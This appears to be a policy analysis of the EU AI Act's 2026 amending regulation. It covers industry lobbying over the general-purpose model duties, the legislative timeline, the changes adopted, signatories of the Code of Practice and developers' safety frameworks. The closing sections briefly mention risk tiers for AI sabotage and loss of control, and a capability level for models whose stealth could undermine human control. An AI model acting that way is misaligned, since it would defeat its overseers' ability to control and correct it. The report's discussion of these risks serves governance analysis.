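- Authorities would lose the right to see source code, including the Commission's right under Article 92(3).
- The AI Office would become independent of the Commission.

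The exemption for existing models would have weakened Article 55 by permanently releasing those models from its duties, instead of giving them until August 2027 to comply. Under DIGITALEUROPE's proposal, older models would still have needed a copyright policy and a summary of training content. If companies had already adapted to the safety duties and mainly objected to the copyright ones, one would expect the proposal to have exempted older models from the copyright duties instead. The exemption would have mattered less as developers replaced their models, and DIGITALEUROPE expected many existing models to come under the rules through major updates.

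DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (16 February 2026) responded to the Commission's proposal by asking lawmakers to separate the high-risk delay from the other amendments and adopt it quickly, with fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. It also asked them to move the AI requirements for machinery, radio equipment and other regulated products into the laws that already govern those products.

DIGITALEUROPE repeated only two of its June demands on models, the removal of source-code access and an independent AI Office. It now limited its request for protection of existing products to AI systems. It also no longer raised adapted models, which the Commission had since addressed in guidelines. It did not ask to delay or repeal Article 55. However, it referred back to its June recommendations, so it may not have given up the demands it left out.

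DIGITALEUROPE noted in February that the model duties had applied since August 2025, "supported by a code of practice in the absence of harmonised standards". It didn't give this as a reason to leave those duties unchanged, but its case for delaying the high-risk duties rested entirely on companies' lack of standards, guidance and working authorities.

Deleting access to source code would weaken enforcement but leave the systemic-risk duties unchanged. DIGITALEUROPE defines source code as the human-readable instructions, excluding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training data and documentation. The AI Office could therefore still test a model without access to its source code. DIGITALEUROPE argued that authorities cannot keep the code safe and that the EU's trade agreement with Japan forbids forced disclosure.

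The lock-in theory predicts that companies will complain about requirements with no counterpart elsewhere, which may include showing source code to a regulator. But DIGITALEUROPE had made that complaint before the duties applied, and about high-risk systems too, so it is weak evidence of whether companies had adapted to Article 55.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) wanted a longer delay to the high-risk rules than the Commission had proposed. Writing for the BDI on 23 February, Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026) asked for 24 months, along with a 24-month deferral of fines. They argued that companies would depend on up to 35 standards and that implementing even one usually takes at least a year. Their summary of demands does not mention the duties on general-purpose models. A short entry near the end covers these models under Articles 51 and 54, which concern classification and representatives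 in the EU.

Two associations that had signed the July letter were satisfied with less than they had asked for. In October the European AI Forum complained in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) of overlapping transparency duties, duplicate paperwork and uneven enforcement between Member States. Its *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) then welcomed the Commission's proposal and said it included many of the changes the forum had called for.

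The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (March 2026) also broadly welcomed the proposal. Its first criticism concerned a mechanism that would have let the Commission start the high-risk duties early if it judged the compliance tools ready. Both associations had asked in July for a delay to the model duties, which the proposal did not include. The German internet industry's association, eco, called the proposed extensions insufficient.

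### What the model developers asked for

Meta made the most far-reaching demand. Its *Call for Evidence* (2025), a 14 October reply to the Commission's omnibus consultation, asked the EU to pause the whole Act and then delete Chapter V. Deleting the chapter would have ended the copyright and documentation duties along with the systemic-risk duties.

Meta argued that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. Lawmakers had added the model duties after the Commission finished its impact assessment, so there was no estimate of their cost. Meta also thought compute was a poor guide to danger, because a huge translation model may be harmless while a smaller model trained for influence operations is not, and because newer models achieve high performance with less compute. Developers also can't measure compute exactly, so the Commission's guidelines allow a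 30% margin.

These arguments mostly concern which models the Act should cover, and the compute threshold creates only a presumption about that. Some of Meta's examples involve the compute a model uses to answer questions, but the threshold counts training compute.

Meta also objected to Article 55 itself. The article requires state-of-the-art evaluation protocols, but Meta believed researchers had not agreed on how to evaluate advanced models. It also requires adequate cybersecurity without defining "adequate". The Code supplies much of the missing detail, but Meta had declined to sign it.

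Meta said the model duties required millions of euros per release and tens of full-time technical staff, but gave no breakdown. It added that other governments had chosen lighter approaches, so the EU had been wrong to expect its rules to become the global standard. In lock-in theory, Meta was describing high continuing costs and little overlap, the conditions that make lobbying for repeal worthwhile. A company seeking repeal has an interest in describing its situation this way. Meta's large American competitors operate in many of the same markets and face much the same foreign laws, so if Meta had less overlap than they did, the difference probably came from its own safety practices.

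Meta's German subsidiary declared in June 2025 that it wanted a pause in implementing the Act, according to *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025) in the Lobbyregister, Germany's public register of lobbying. It had been sending a paper on the subject to ministries and members of parliament since May. It also wanted the Code and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models revised, according to the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025). The October submission went to the digital ministry and members of parliament within a week, and the Lobbyregister's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2025) lists further papers until May 2026.

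In *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a two-page paper sent to the ministry on 26 March 2026, Meta asked for a pause of the full Act, including the model duties, until at least August 2028. It no longer mentioned deleting Chapter V. The model duties had applied for almost eight months by then, so lawmakers would have had to suspend them. Meta also supported a proposal from Parliament that national authorities should consider competitiveness and innovation when they enforce the Act, and wanted to extend it to the AI Office. Meta sent the ministry a 44-page paper on the same day, so the short one may not contain everything it wanted.

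OpenAI was also critical at first, urging policymakers in its 2025 *EU Economic Blueprint* to "reset and rethink" their approach to regulating AI, as PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reports. In its *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0*, from January 2026, OpenAI supported the omnibus and further simplification but did not ask to pause or repeal the model duties. It noted that it had been the first American developer to sign the Code. It also wanted the international network of AI safety institutes to promote mutual recognition of safety and security tests.

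This request fits the theory of path dependence, because a company that has already built a testing programme would benefit from having its tests count in several countries. But the *Blueprint* is not a complete list of what OpenAI wanted. Most of it is about getting Europeans to use more AI, and OpenAI refers readers to its separate reply to the consultation for more recommendations.

It is unclear what Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral asked for in the consultation. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the July letter, so before the Code came out Mistral was on record as wanting the model duties delayed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, belongs to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose European branch was lobbying for a more relaxed approach to the Act in the summer of 2025, according to IAPP. But Meta and Apple are also members, so the association's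 position may not be Google's.

### When the model duties dropped out

| Date | Source | High-risk rules | Model duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Draghi's report | Less regulation in general | Criticism of the compute threshold |
| 4 June 2025 | DIGITALEUROPE | Delay tied to standards | Exemption for existing models; no source-code access |
| 3 July 2025 | EU AI Champions Initiative | Two-year delay | Two-year delay |
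| 16 September 2025 | Draghi's speech | Pause | No pause |
| 14 October 2025 | Meta | Pause and narrowing | Pause, then deletion |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Support for the omnibus | No pause or repeal |
| 16 February 2026 | DIGITALEUROPE | Delay to fixed dates | No source-code access |
| 23 February 2026 | Khubbeeva and Pühl for the BDI | 24-month delay | Not among the main demands |
| 26 March 2026 | Meta | Pause to August 2028 | Pause to August 2028 |

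After July 2025, only Meta's papers in the table ask for a pause of the model duties. The change seems to have come between early July and mid-September. In those ten weeks the Code came out, the Commission published its guidelines and the duties began to apply, so the dates can't show whether the Code and guidelines mattered more than the start of the duties. Lock-in would more likely have caused a gradual decline in requests for a pause as companies built up their procedures, though many of them may have finished preparing when the duties began.

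Meta had not signed the Code, so its continued opposition to the duties fits the explanation based on compliance tools. This is weak support, because Meta may have refused to sign for the same reasons it wanted the duties removed.

The Commission proposed in November 2025 to leave Article 55 alone, so the papers from 2026 can't explain that choice. Associations tend to comment on the current proposal. DIGITALEUROPE complained that the rush to secure the high-risk delay left no room for other improvements, and a group in that position has good reason to ask for few changes. But both the July signatories and Meta had asked for relief from the model duties before November, so a lack of objections can't be why the Commission left those duties alone.

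Published demands are also only one part of lobbying. SiliconANGLE reported that in early July 2025 Commission officials and Member States were negotiating privately over how to soften the guidelines and simplify the timetable. Public registers provide some further information, but the detail varies. Meta's entries in the German register (Lobbyregister) link to the papers it sent, while OpenAI's entry, *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* (2024), gives its aim only as innovative and competitive AI regulation. None of these entries covers what the companies told officials in Brussels.

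The trade associations may have been silent on the systemic-risk duties because of who their members are. DIGITALEUROPE represents more than 56,000 businesses, and very few of them can have trained a model above the threshold. A developer's silence is harder to interpret. The developer may have accepted the duties, or it may have still disliked them but decided that opposing them would fail. If it had just signed the Code, it also had a reason not to publicly attack duties it had promised to follow.

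## What the amending law changed and left alone

The European Commission received 513 replies, including Meta's, to its autumn 2025 call for evidence on simplifying digital law. On 19 November, five weeks after the deadline for replies, it proposed the AI Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk rules, relax several smaller duties and give the AI Office more AI systems to supervise. Neither the proposal nor the law that Parliament and the Council adopted in the summer of 2026 changed the articles that classify general-purpose models and set out their providers' duties.

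### From the proposal to the Official Journal

The Commission published its proposal without an impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". It expected them to save companies, public authorities and the public between €297 million and €433 million.

The largest change was to delay the high-risk duties. Those for the uses in Annex III would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were ready, and those for the products in Annex I twelve months after. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would still begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

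Cyprus, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2026, removed the trigger and kept the two final dates as fixed dates in the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), from 12 February. Governments that commented on this point supported the change. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed dates essential for legal certainty, and Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective of the omnibus.

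The governments were also short of time. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that without a new law by 2 August 2026, the original high-risk timetable would have applied. Finland therefore opposed additions that could slow the talks, such as the ban Spain wanted on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Belgium supported the ban but did not want it to delay the rest of the law.

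The Council adopted its position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By 15 April the negotiators had agreed on several points, mainly technical ones, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* reports. Two days later, the presidency of the Council of the EU (2026) asked governments for flexibility on five topics, including the wording of the new bans and the deadline for national test environments known as regulatory sandboxes.

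The second trilogue, on 28 April, failed. (Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament* (2026) gives the date as 28 March, evidently a slip, since Parliament had only just adopted its position by then.) The law-firm summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on Mondaq, attributes the delay to disagreement over Annex I, the list of product-safety laws that the AI Act works alongside. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said she was "very confident" about the next meeting, on 6 May, and negotiators reached a deal there or in the hours that followed.

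The formal steps took another eleven weeks. The Member States' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

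### What changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act. These are the main ones, with the Commission's original proposal for comparison:

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | From 2 August 2026 | When support tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
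| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2027 | When support tools are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | High-risk rules of the AI Act apply directly | No change | Requirements move to the EU's machinery law |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level as best they can | Governments and the Commission encourage companies | Companies must support it, without guaranteeing a level |
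| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No change | Two bans, from 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Existing systems have until 2 February 2027 | Existing systems have until 2 December 2026 |
| Systems built on the provider's own model | AI Office may supervise | AI Office alone supervises, except for Annex I products | AI Office alone supervises, with more exceptions |
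| Codes of practice for models | Commission may approve them by implementing act | Power removed | Power removed |
| Duties on general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

Machinery makers will still have to meet requirements like those of the AI Act. The Commission must add these requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission can lift individual AI Act requirements where the product's own law protects people at least as well. DIGITALEUROPE got only part of what it wanted, because it had asked for radio equipment and other products to move out of the AI Act too.

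The negotiators added this second arrangement during the trilogues, probably to settle the argument over product law that had broken up the April meeting. In the 8 May version of their working document, the recital that explains the arrangement has text only in the column for the emerging agreement, and none in the columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position or the Council's position.

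The Commission did not propose the ban on "nudifier" systems, but the ban seems to have been in at least one other institution's position before the talks. In its note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's presidency referred to the Council's original text on the bans, and Parliament's announcement of the deal quotes one of its negotiators calling the nudifier ban a key part of Parliament's mandate. *The trilogue deal is done*, a law firm's client alert from June, nevertheless lists the ban among provisions that no institution had in its position before the talks. Spain had raised the idea by February, so a government was able to get a new provision into the law despite the lack of time. A government that wanted to change the model duties could have tried the same.

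The AI Office gained the most power. If a model developer or its sister company sells a CV-sorting tool built on the developer's model, the AI Office is now the only authority that supervises the tool. A national authority still supervises tools that outside firms build on the same model. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that the new tasks in its proposal would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

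Parliament and the Council gave the Commission less freedom than it had asked for. They kept national authorities in charge of AI in critical infrastructure and the courts, and of systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The Commission had also wanted to define the AI Office's enforcement powers over AI systems later, in its own implementing act. The legislators instead wrote those powers into the law, in four new articles on inspections, binding commitments, fines and the rights of the companies involved.

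Some critics of the AI Act thought the changes did very little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and most of those demands are still in the Act but apply later. The legislators reduced them slightly, for example by narrowing the definition of a safety component and simplifying paperwork for mid-sized companies.

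Her criticism narrows the question of why the model duties survived. Legislators also kept most of the high-risk duties in the law. The main difference is that companies got more time to comply with the high-risk duties but not with the model duties.

### The articles on general-purpose models

None of the 43 amendments changes Articles 51 to 55 (on models and their providers), Articles 88 to 94 (on the Commission's powers to supervise those providers), or Article 101 (on fines). The amendments also keep the dates for the start of the Commission's enforcement powers and for models that were on the market before August 2025.

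The legislators rewrote Article 97, which governs the Commission's delegated acts, but kept the Commission's power to update the compute threshold for systemic risk.

The amending law therefore met none of the industry's demands about models. It did not include the pause Meta wanted, the independent AI Office DIGITALEUROPE wanted, or the permanent exemption for existing models that DIGITALEUROPE had suggested earlier. The Commission kept its right to see source code, which DIGITALEUROPE had wanted to end, and the AI Office can now also ask for the source code of high-risk systems under its supervision.

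Existing high-risk systems received more generous treatment. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a system in November 2027, a month before the Annex III rules begin, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. It loses this protection if it significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act already had such a rule, and recital 39 of the new law clarifies that it covers later units of the same type.

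Model developers acquired a few new obligations outside the chapter on models. Anyone who supplies an AI model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider will get. The new law expressly names model suppliers and adds a fine for breaking this rule. The rule will apply together with the other high-risk duties. Developers that offer image generators must also have reasonable safeguards against sexual deepfakes where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The law also gives developers a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias in their models.

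It is unclear whether anyone in Parliament or the Council tried to change Articles 51 to 55. The Commission's proposal contained no such amendment. The recitals of the Cypriot presidency's February text, in which the Council of the EU explains its main changes, do not mention one either. If a government or a member of Parliament proposed a change later, it did not reach the final law. Even the four-column document records only the positions each institution formally adopted, so an amendment that failed in a committee or a working group would not appear in it.

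The result fits the idea that the Commission was protecting its own powers. It proposed no changes to the duties on general-purpose AI models, asked for a larger role for the AI Office and kept August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers. It did make a small concession by offering to give up its power to approve codes of practice.

This explanation works less well for Parliament and the Council, which were evidently willing to limit the Commission's powers, since they cut back its plans for supervising AI systems. They may have done so because national authorities already supervised banks, police forces and critical infrastructure and did not want to lose that work. No national authority had been supervising general-purpose models. That would explain why governments did not try to take that job from the Commission, but not why they did not reduce the duties.

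The amending law left the duties on copyright and training content in Article 53 as intact as the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. This counts against fear of AI dangers as the main reason the duties survived, especially since European companies had complained about copyright liability in the summer of 2025. It also counts against the lock-in explanation if developers had adapted more to one set of duties than to the other. It is consistent with the explanations based on the calendar, compliance tools and the Commission's own interests, which apply equally to both sets.

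This is only moderate evidence, because different duties can survive for different reasons. Publishers and other rights holders had reasons unrelated to safety for wanting to keep the copyright duties.

Another problem with the fear explanation is that the final law does not strengthen Article 55. The legislators did respond to a different new danger. In recital 10, they justify the two new bans by the spread since 2024 of systems that generate intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They raise no similar concern in any recital about models that could help with cyberattacks or escape human control.

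Lawmakers may also have kept the model duties because they were reluctant to reopen the compromise behind the original AI Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations. However, lawmakers did change the literacy duty and the rules for machinery, which were part of the same compromise.

### What happened to the Code of Practice

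In the chapter on models, the amending law changed only Article 56(6). That provision had allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of Member State representatives. The Act never explained what general validity would mean for companies that had not signed, but it might have made the Code something like a common set of rules for the whole industry, including Meta.

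In November 2025 the Commission proposed to give up this power, and the legislators agreed. Under the new text, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and must publish its assessment of the code's adequacy. The 2024 text already required publication, but it gave the assessment to the AI Office and the AI Board jointly, so the Member States on the Board have gone from sharing the decision to advising the Commission on it.

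The official reason changed during the negotiations. In November the Commission wrote only that the EU should set uniform conditions for applying the Act where this was strictly necessary, and the February compromise text repeated that. In recital 41 of the final law, the legislators added that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, and concluded that they do not strictly need approval by implementing act.

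This weakens the Code in two respects. The legislators have stated in a recital that signatories get no presumption of conformity, contrary to King & Spalding's reading, although a recital only guides the interpretation of a law and is not binding by itself. The Commission has also lost its most direct way of extending the Code to companies that refuse to sign.

In another respect, the change makes the Code more secure. The same recital states that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Signatories therefore no longer have to wonder whether the Code also needs formal approval, and Member States can no longer block approval in a committee vote. The recital appears to contain a drafting error. It cites Article 54(2), which covers companies' representatives in the EU, but must mean Article 55(2), which lets signatories rely on a code for the systemic-risk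 duties. The error should have no practical effect because Article 55(2) is unchanged.

Article 56(9), which the legislators did not amend, still allows the Commission to set common rules for the model duties by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate. However, the Commission can no longer give an adequate code general validity. Little changes day to day for a company that has signed a code.

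The amendment counts slightly against the lock-in explanation. If the legislators had valued the Code as the centre of a system that companies had built their procedures around, they could have strengthened its legal status. Instead, they made it simpler to administer and described its legal effect as limited.

### The reasons given for delay

The legislators explain the postponement of the high-risk rules in recitals 2 and 40. The standards, common specifications and guidance that companies needed in order to comply were late, and the national authorities and conformity assessment bodies that would check compliance had not been set up in time. According to recital 40, keeping the original date would have raised costs more than was justified.

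Most of this did not apply to general-purpose models. Their providers do not need a conformity assessment, and they answer to the Commission, so they do not depend on Member States setting up their authorities. Harmonised standards were missing for models too, but providers had the Code of Practice, the Commission's guidelines and a template for the summary of training content. The Commission's proposal listed the Code first among the initiatives that clarify the rules.

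The official reasons therefore support the explanation based on compliance tools. The Commission's trigger would have tied the new dates to the arrival of standards or other support tools. Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger but kept the same final dates and instructed the Commission to have the support measures ready in time.

This evidence calls for some caution, because legislators choose which reasons to put in a recital, and missing standards are a more respectable reason than pressure from European industry. The rest of the AI Omnibus shows that lawmakers were prepared to relax the Act on other grounds too. They moved machinery because two laws overlapped, softened the literacy duty because it burdened smaller companies, and gave providers of existing systems four more months to mark AI-generated content to avoid disrupting the market.

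Lawmakers who wanted to lighten the model duties could have used one of these arguments. Overlap would have been hard to argue, because no other EU law required similar safety tests of models. The burden on small companies would have been a weak argument for changing Article 55, since small companies rarely train models above the threshold. Market disruption would have been easier to argue before August 2025 than after, when developers were already selling models under the new rules. This gives some support to the explanation that the duties survived because they fall on few companies, most of them foreign. The stated reasons for relaxing other rules concerned burdens on many firms, and the AI Omnibus contains several concessions for small and mid-sized ones.

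The law's negotiators gave no clear account of why they left the model duties alone. The closest the Commission came was a remark in its proposal that the bans and the obligations for general-purpose models "are already applicable", while most provisions, in particular those on high-risk systems, would start later. In its press release of 16 June, Parliament described the law as helping companies comply while "maintaining the law’s main provisions and risk-based approach". That describes the outcome without explaining it, and it applies as much to the high-risk rules as to the model duties. The recitals do not mention Article 55, but recitals normally give reasons only for what legislators changed, so the omission is not evidence for or against any of the explanations.

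### Whether it helped that the duties already applied

The Commission's remark suggests that the duties on general-purpose AI models survived because of timing. The literacy duty is a good test of that explanation because it had applied for even longer.

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, six months longer than the duties on general-purpose AI models. It originally required every company that provides or uses AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among the staff who work with those systems. A company that complied on time had decided what its staff needed to know, and probably arranged some training, well before the Commission proposed the amending law.

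The Commission nevertheless proposed to end the duty. Governments and the Commission would have had to encourage companies to train their staff, and only companies dealing with high-risk systems would have kept binding obligations. The Commission argued that the duty was "unspecified", that a single solution did not suit all companies, and that the duty was a burden, especially for smaller ones.

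The Cypriot presidency kept this approach in February. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), adds that companies with high-risk systems would still have literacy-related obligations. Estonia objected in its comments to the Council. It considered AI literacy necessary for competitiveness and thought Member States and the Commission should help companies meet the duty rather than take it over from them.

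The final law is closer to Estonia's view. Companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Governments and the Commission must help them, and the Commission must also publish practical examples. A company whose employees use a chatbot can probably now comply by offering a suitable course, even if some employees learn little from it. Under the old wording, an authority could have asked whether the course was enough.

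The legislators weakened a duty that had applied for almost eighteen months, which counts against the claim that a rule is safe once it applies. Whatever companies had spent on training by November 2025 also did not stop the Commission from proposing to abolish the duty. This counts against the popular version of the lock-in explanation, in which companies' advance spending protects a rule.

The case is weaker evidence about the version of lock-in that depends on overlap with other requirements. A company that uses AI has its own reasons to train its staff, so much of the training would probably have continued without Article 4. If that overlap was large, companies should have had little reason to want the duty gone, and the Commission's proposal to remove it would be evidence against the theory. But nobody seems to have measured how much training companies did only because the law required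 it. The literacy duty was also an easier target than the model duties because it fell on nearly every business in Europe, its wording was vague, and companies had no code of practice for it.

Other parts of the AI Omnibus allow a broader comparison:

| Rule | Already applied in November 2025? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Yes | Softened |
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Yes | Extended by two bans |
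| Duties on model providers (Articles 53 and 55) | Yes | Unchanged |
| Approval of codes of practice (Article 56(6)) | Yes | Removed |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | No | Delayed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | No | Delayed by 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content (Article 50(2)) | No | Four more months for existing systems |
| Commission's enforcement powers over model providers | No | Unchanged |

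Whether a rule already applied is a good guide to whether the legislators postponed it, but not to whether they rewrote it. They delayed only rules that had yet to begin and suspended none that already applied, although Meta had asked them to. Of the four rules in the table that already applied, they changed three, in one case making the Act stricter.

Among the rules that had not yet begun to apply, only those in the last row, the Commission's powers over model providers, were not postponed. Postponing them would have given developers most of the practical benefit of a pause. The idea of delaying penalties separately from duties was in circulation, since the BDI had asked for a deferral of fines. The calendar does not explain why the legislators left these powers alone. Nor do the missing standards and national authorities, since the Commission did not need them to enforce the rules on models.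 The Commission's interest in its own powers gives a reason why its proposal left them alone, but Parliament and the Council could have added a postponement during the negotiations, as they did with the two bans.

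## What developers did

When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, most of the large developers had signed the Code of Practice, and about a dozen companies had published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities. These steps look like the adaptation that the lock-in explanation depends on, but the first of the policies date from 2023, before any EU duty applied, so developers may have done much of the work for other reasons.

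### Who signed the Code

The Commission announced the first signatures on 1 August 2025, the day before the model duties began. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The Commission had published the full list by 11 August, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. By September 2026 the list had 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter only. At least four of the original signatories have therefore left the list, and the Commission does not explain why. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM are still on it.

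The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies adapted to Article 55, because a company without a systemic-risk model can sign the safety chapter without having to act on it yet. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

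METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, names twelve companies with published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports finding no published framework for three Chinese developers.

| Companies | Code of Practice (September 2026) | Public safety framework (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Yes |
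| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Yes |
| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | Signed | Not among METR's twelve |
| G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA | Not on the list | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Not on the list | None found |

Seven of the twelve companies with a public framework signed the safety chapter. Mistral also signed, though it had not published a framework. It may have written one for the AI Office, since the Code does not always require publication.

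xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It is the clearest case of a developer that treated the two halves of the Code differently, and the half it accepted was the one on safety. But its signature is weak evidence that it had adapted. The framework it published in August 2025 named no body to oversee risk management and no audit function, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also argued that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test reveals, whereas the Code lets a signatory proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. xAI may have given the AI Office a stricter version.

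Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainties, PPC Land reported. Meta already had a safety framework and dated a new version 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out, so the lack of one cannot have been the reason. In August 2026 Meta accepted a separate voluntary EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content, according to De Biase (2026), *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

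Article 55 still applies in full to Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other company that has not signed the Code if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. Its duties therefore also cover companies that have shown no public sign of setting up any process to meet them.

Signing the Code does not commit a company permanently. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and the European Commission says it will invite signatories to sign each updated version. The signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which aims to make companies apply the Code consistently. Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026) dates the taskforce's announcement to 2 February 2026. The taskforce could make the Code harder to abandon, but it began more than two months after the Commission proposed leaving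 Article 55 unchanged.

### The companies' own frameworks came first

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy that month, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework the same year. Google became the third large developer with a framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the GovAI institute. All three had a framework before the AI Act entered into force, and more than a year before the Code came out.

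Other developers followed after an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. Four more joined later. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that companies announced over half of the existing frameworks in 2025. The timing could equally be due to the Seoul promise or to the EU duties, which began that year.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that industry best practice and providers' experience informed the drafters' work. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it said the required safety frameworks would "build upon" its own policy. OpenAI said that signing reinforced measures it had pioneered. Both companies had an interest in appearing to be ahead of the law, but the dates support their claims. METR had already noted in August 2024 that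 every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are also the core of the Code's approach.

This reverses part of the lock-in explanation. If the EU codified what leading developers were already doing, they had little reason to fight Article 55, and the money they had spent on complying with EU law may not have influenced them.

### Risk tiers before and after the Code

The Code's requirement to define risk tiers partly matched existing practice and partly changed it. The Code requires measurable tiers of capability for the four risks that signatories must always examine, but allows other criteria for some other risks.

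| Company | Before the Code | First changes after the Code | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds that trigger higher safety levels | December 2025: separate compliance framework with tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and for sabotage and loss of control | Harmful manipulation added by July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | September 2025: harmful manipulation added; explicit decisions on whether risks are acceptable | April 2026: lower "tracked" levels and stricter security |
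| OpenAI | Thresholds in three tracked categories | May 2026: separate framework with three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control, and none for manipulation | No known revision |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the most detailed public tiers of the three. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model gives little more help than a search engine, or gives experts a minor advantage. A Tier 2 model can help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would have to define a fourth tier if a model reached Tier 3.

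OpenAI (2026) explains that the new document applies relevant parts of its older Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. The older framework remains in force and may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also separated its new document from its older framework. It writes in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that much of the new document reflects practices it had followed for years. Anthropic published the document shortly before the Californian law took effect and meant it to serve for "other regulatory requirements" too, so it did not write it only for the EU.

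Google kept a single framework. Since 2024, it had included Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. The 2025 revision added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), which the Code also requires. In April 2026, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The GovAI commentary welcomes these lower levels but finds them imprecise. One applies when a model's stealth and awareness of its situation might significantly undermine human control, but it is unclear which tests would show this. The Code requires tiers to be measurable, so Google may need to refine this one.

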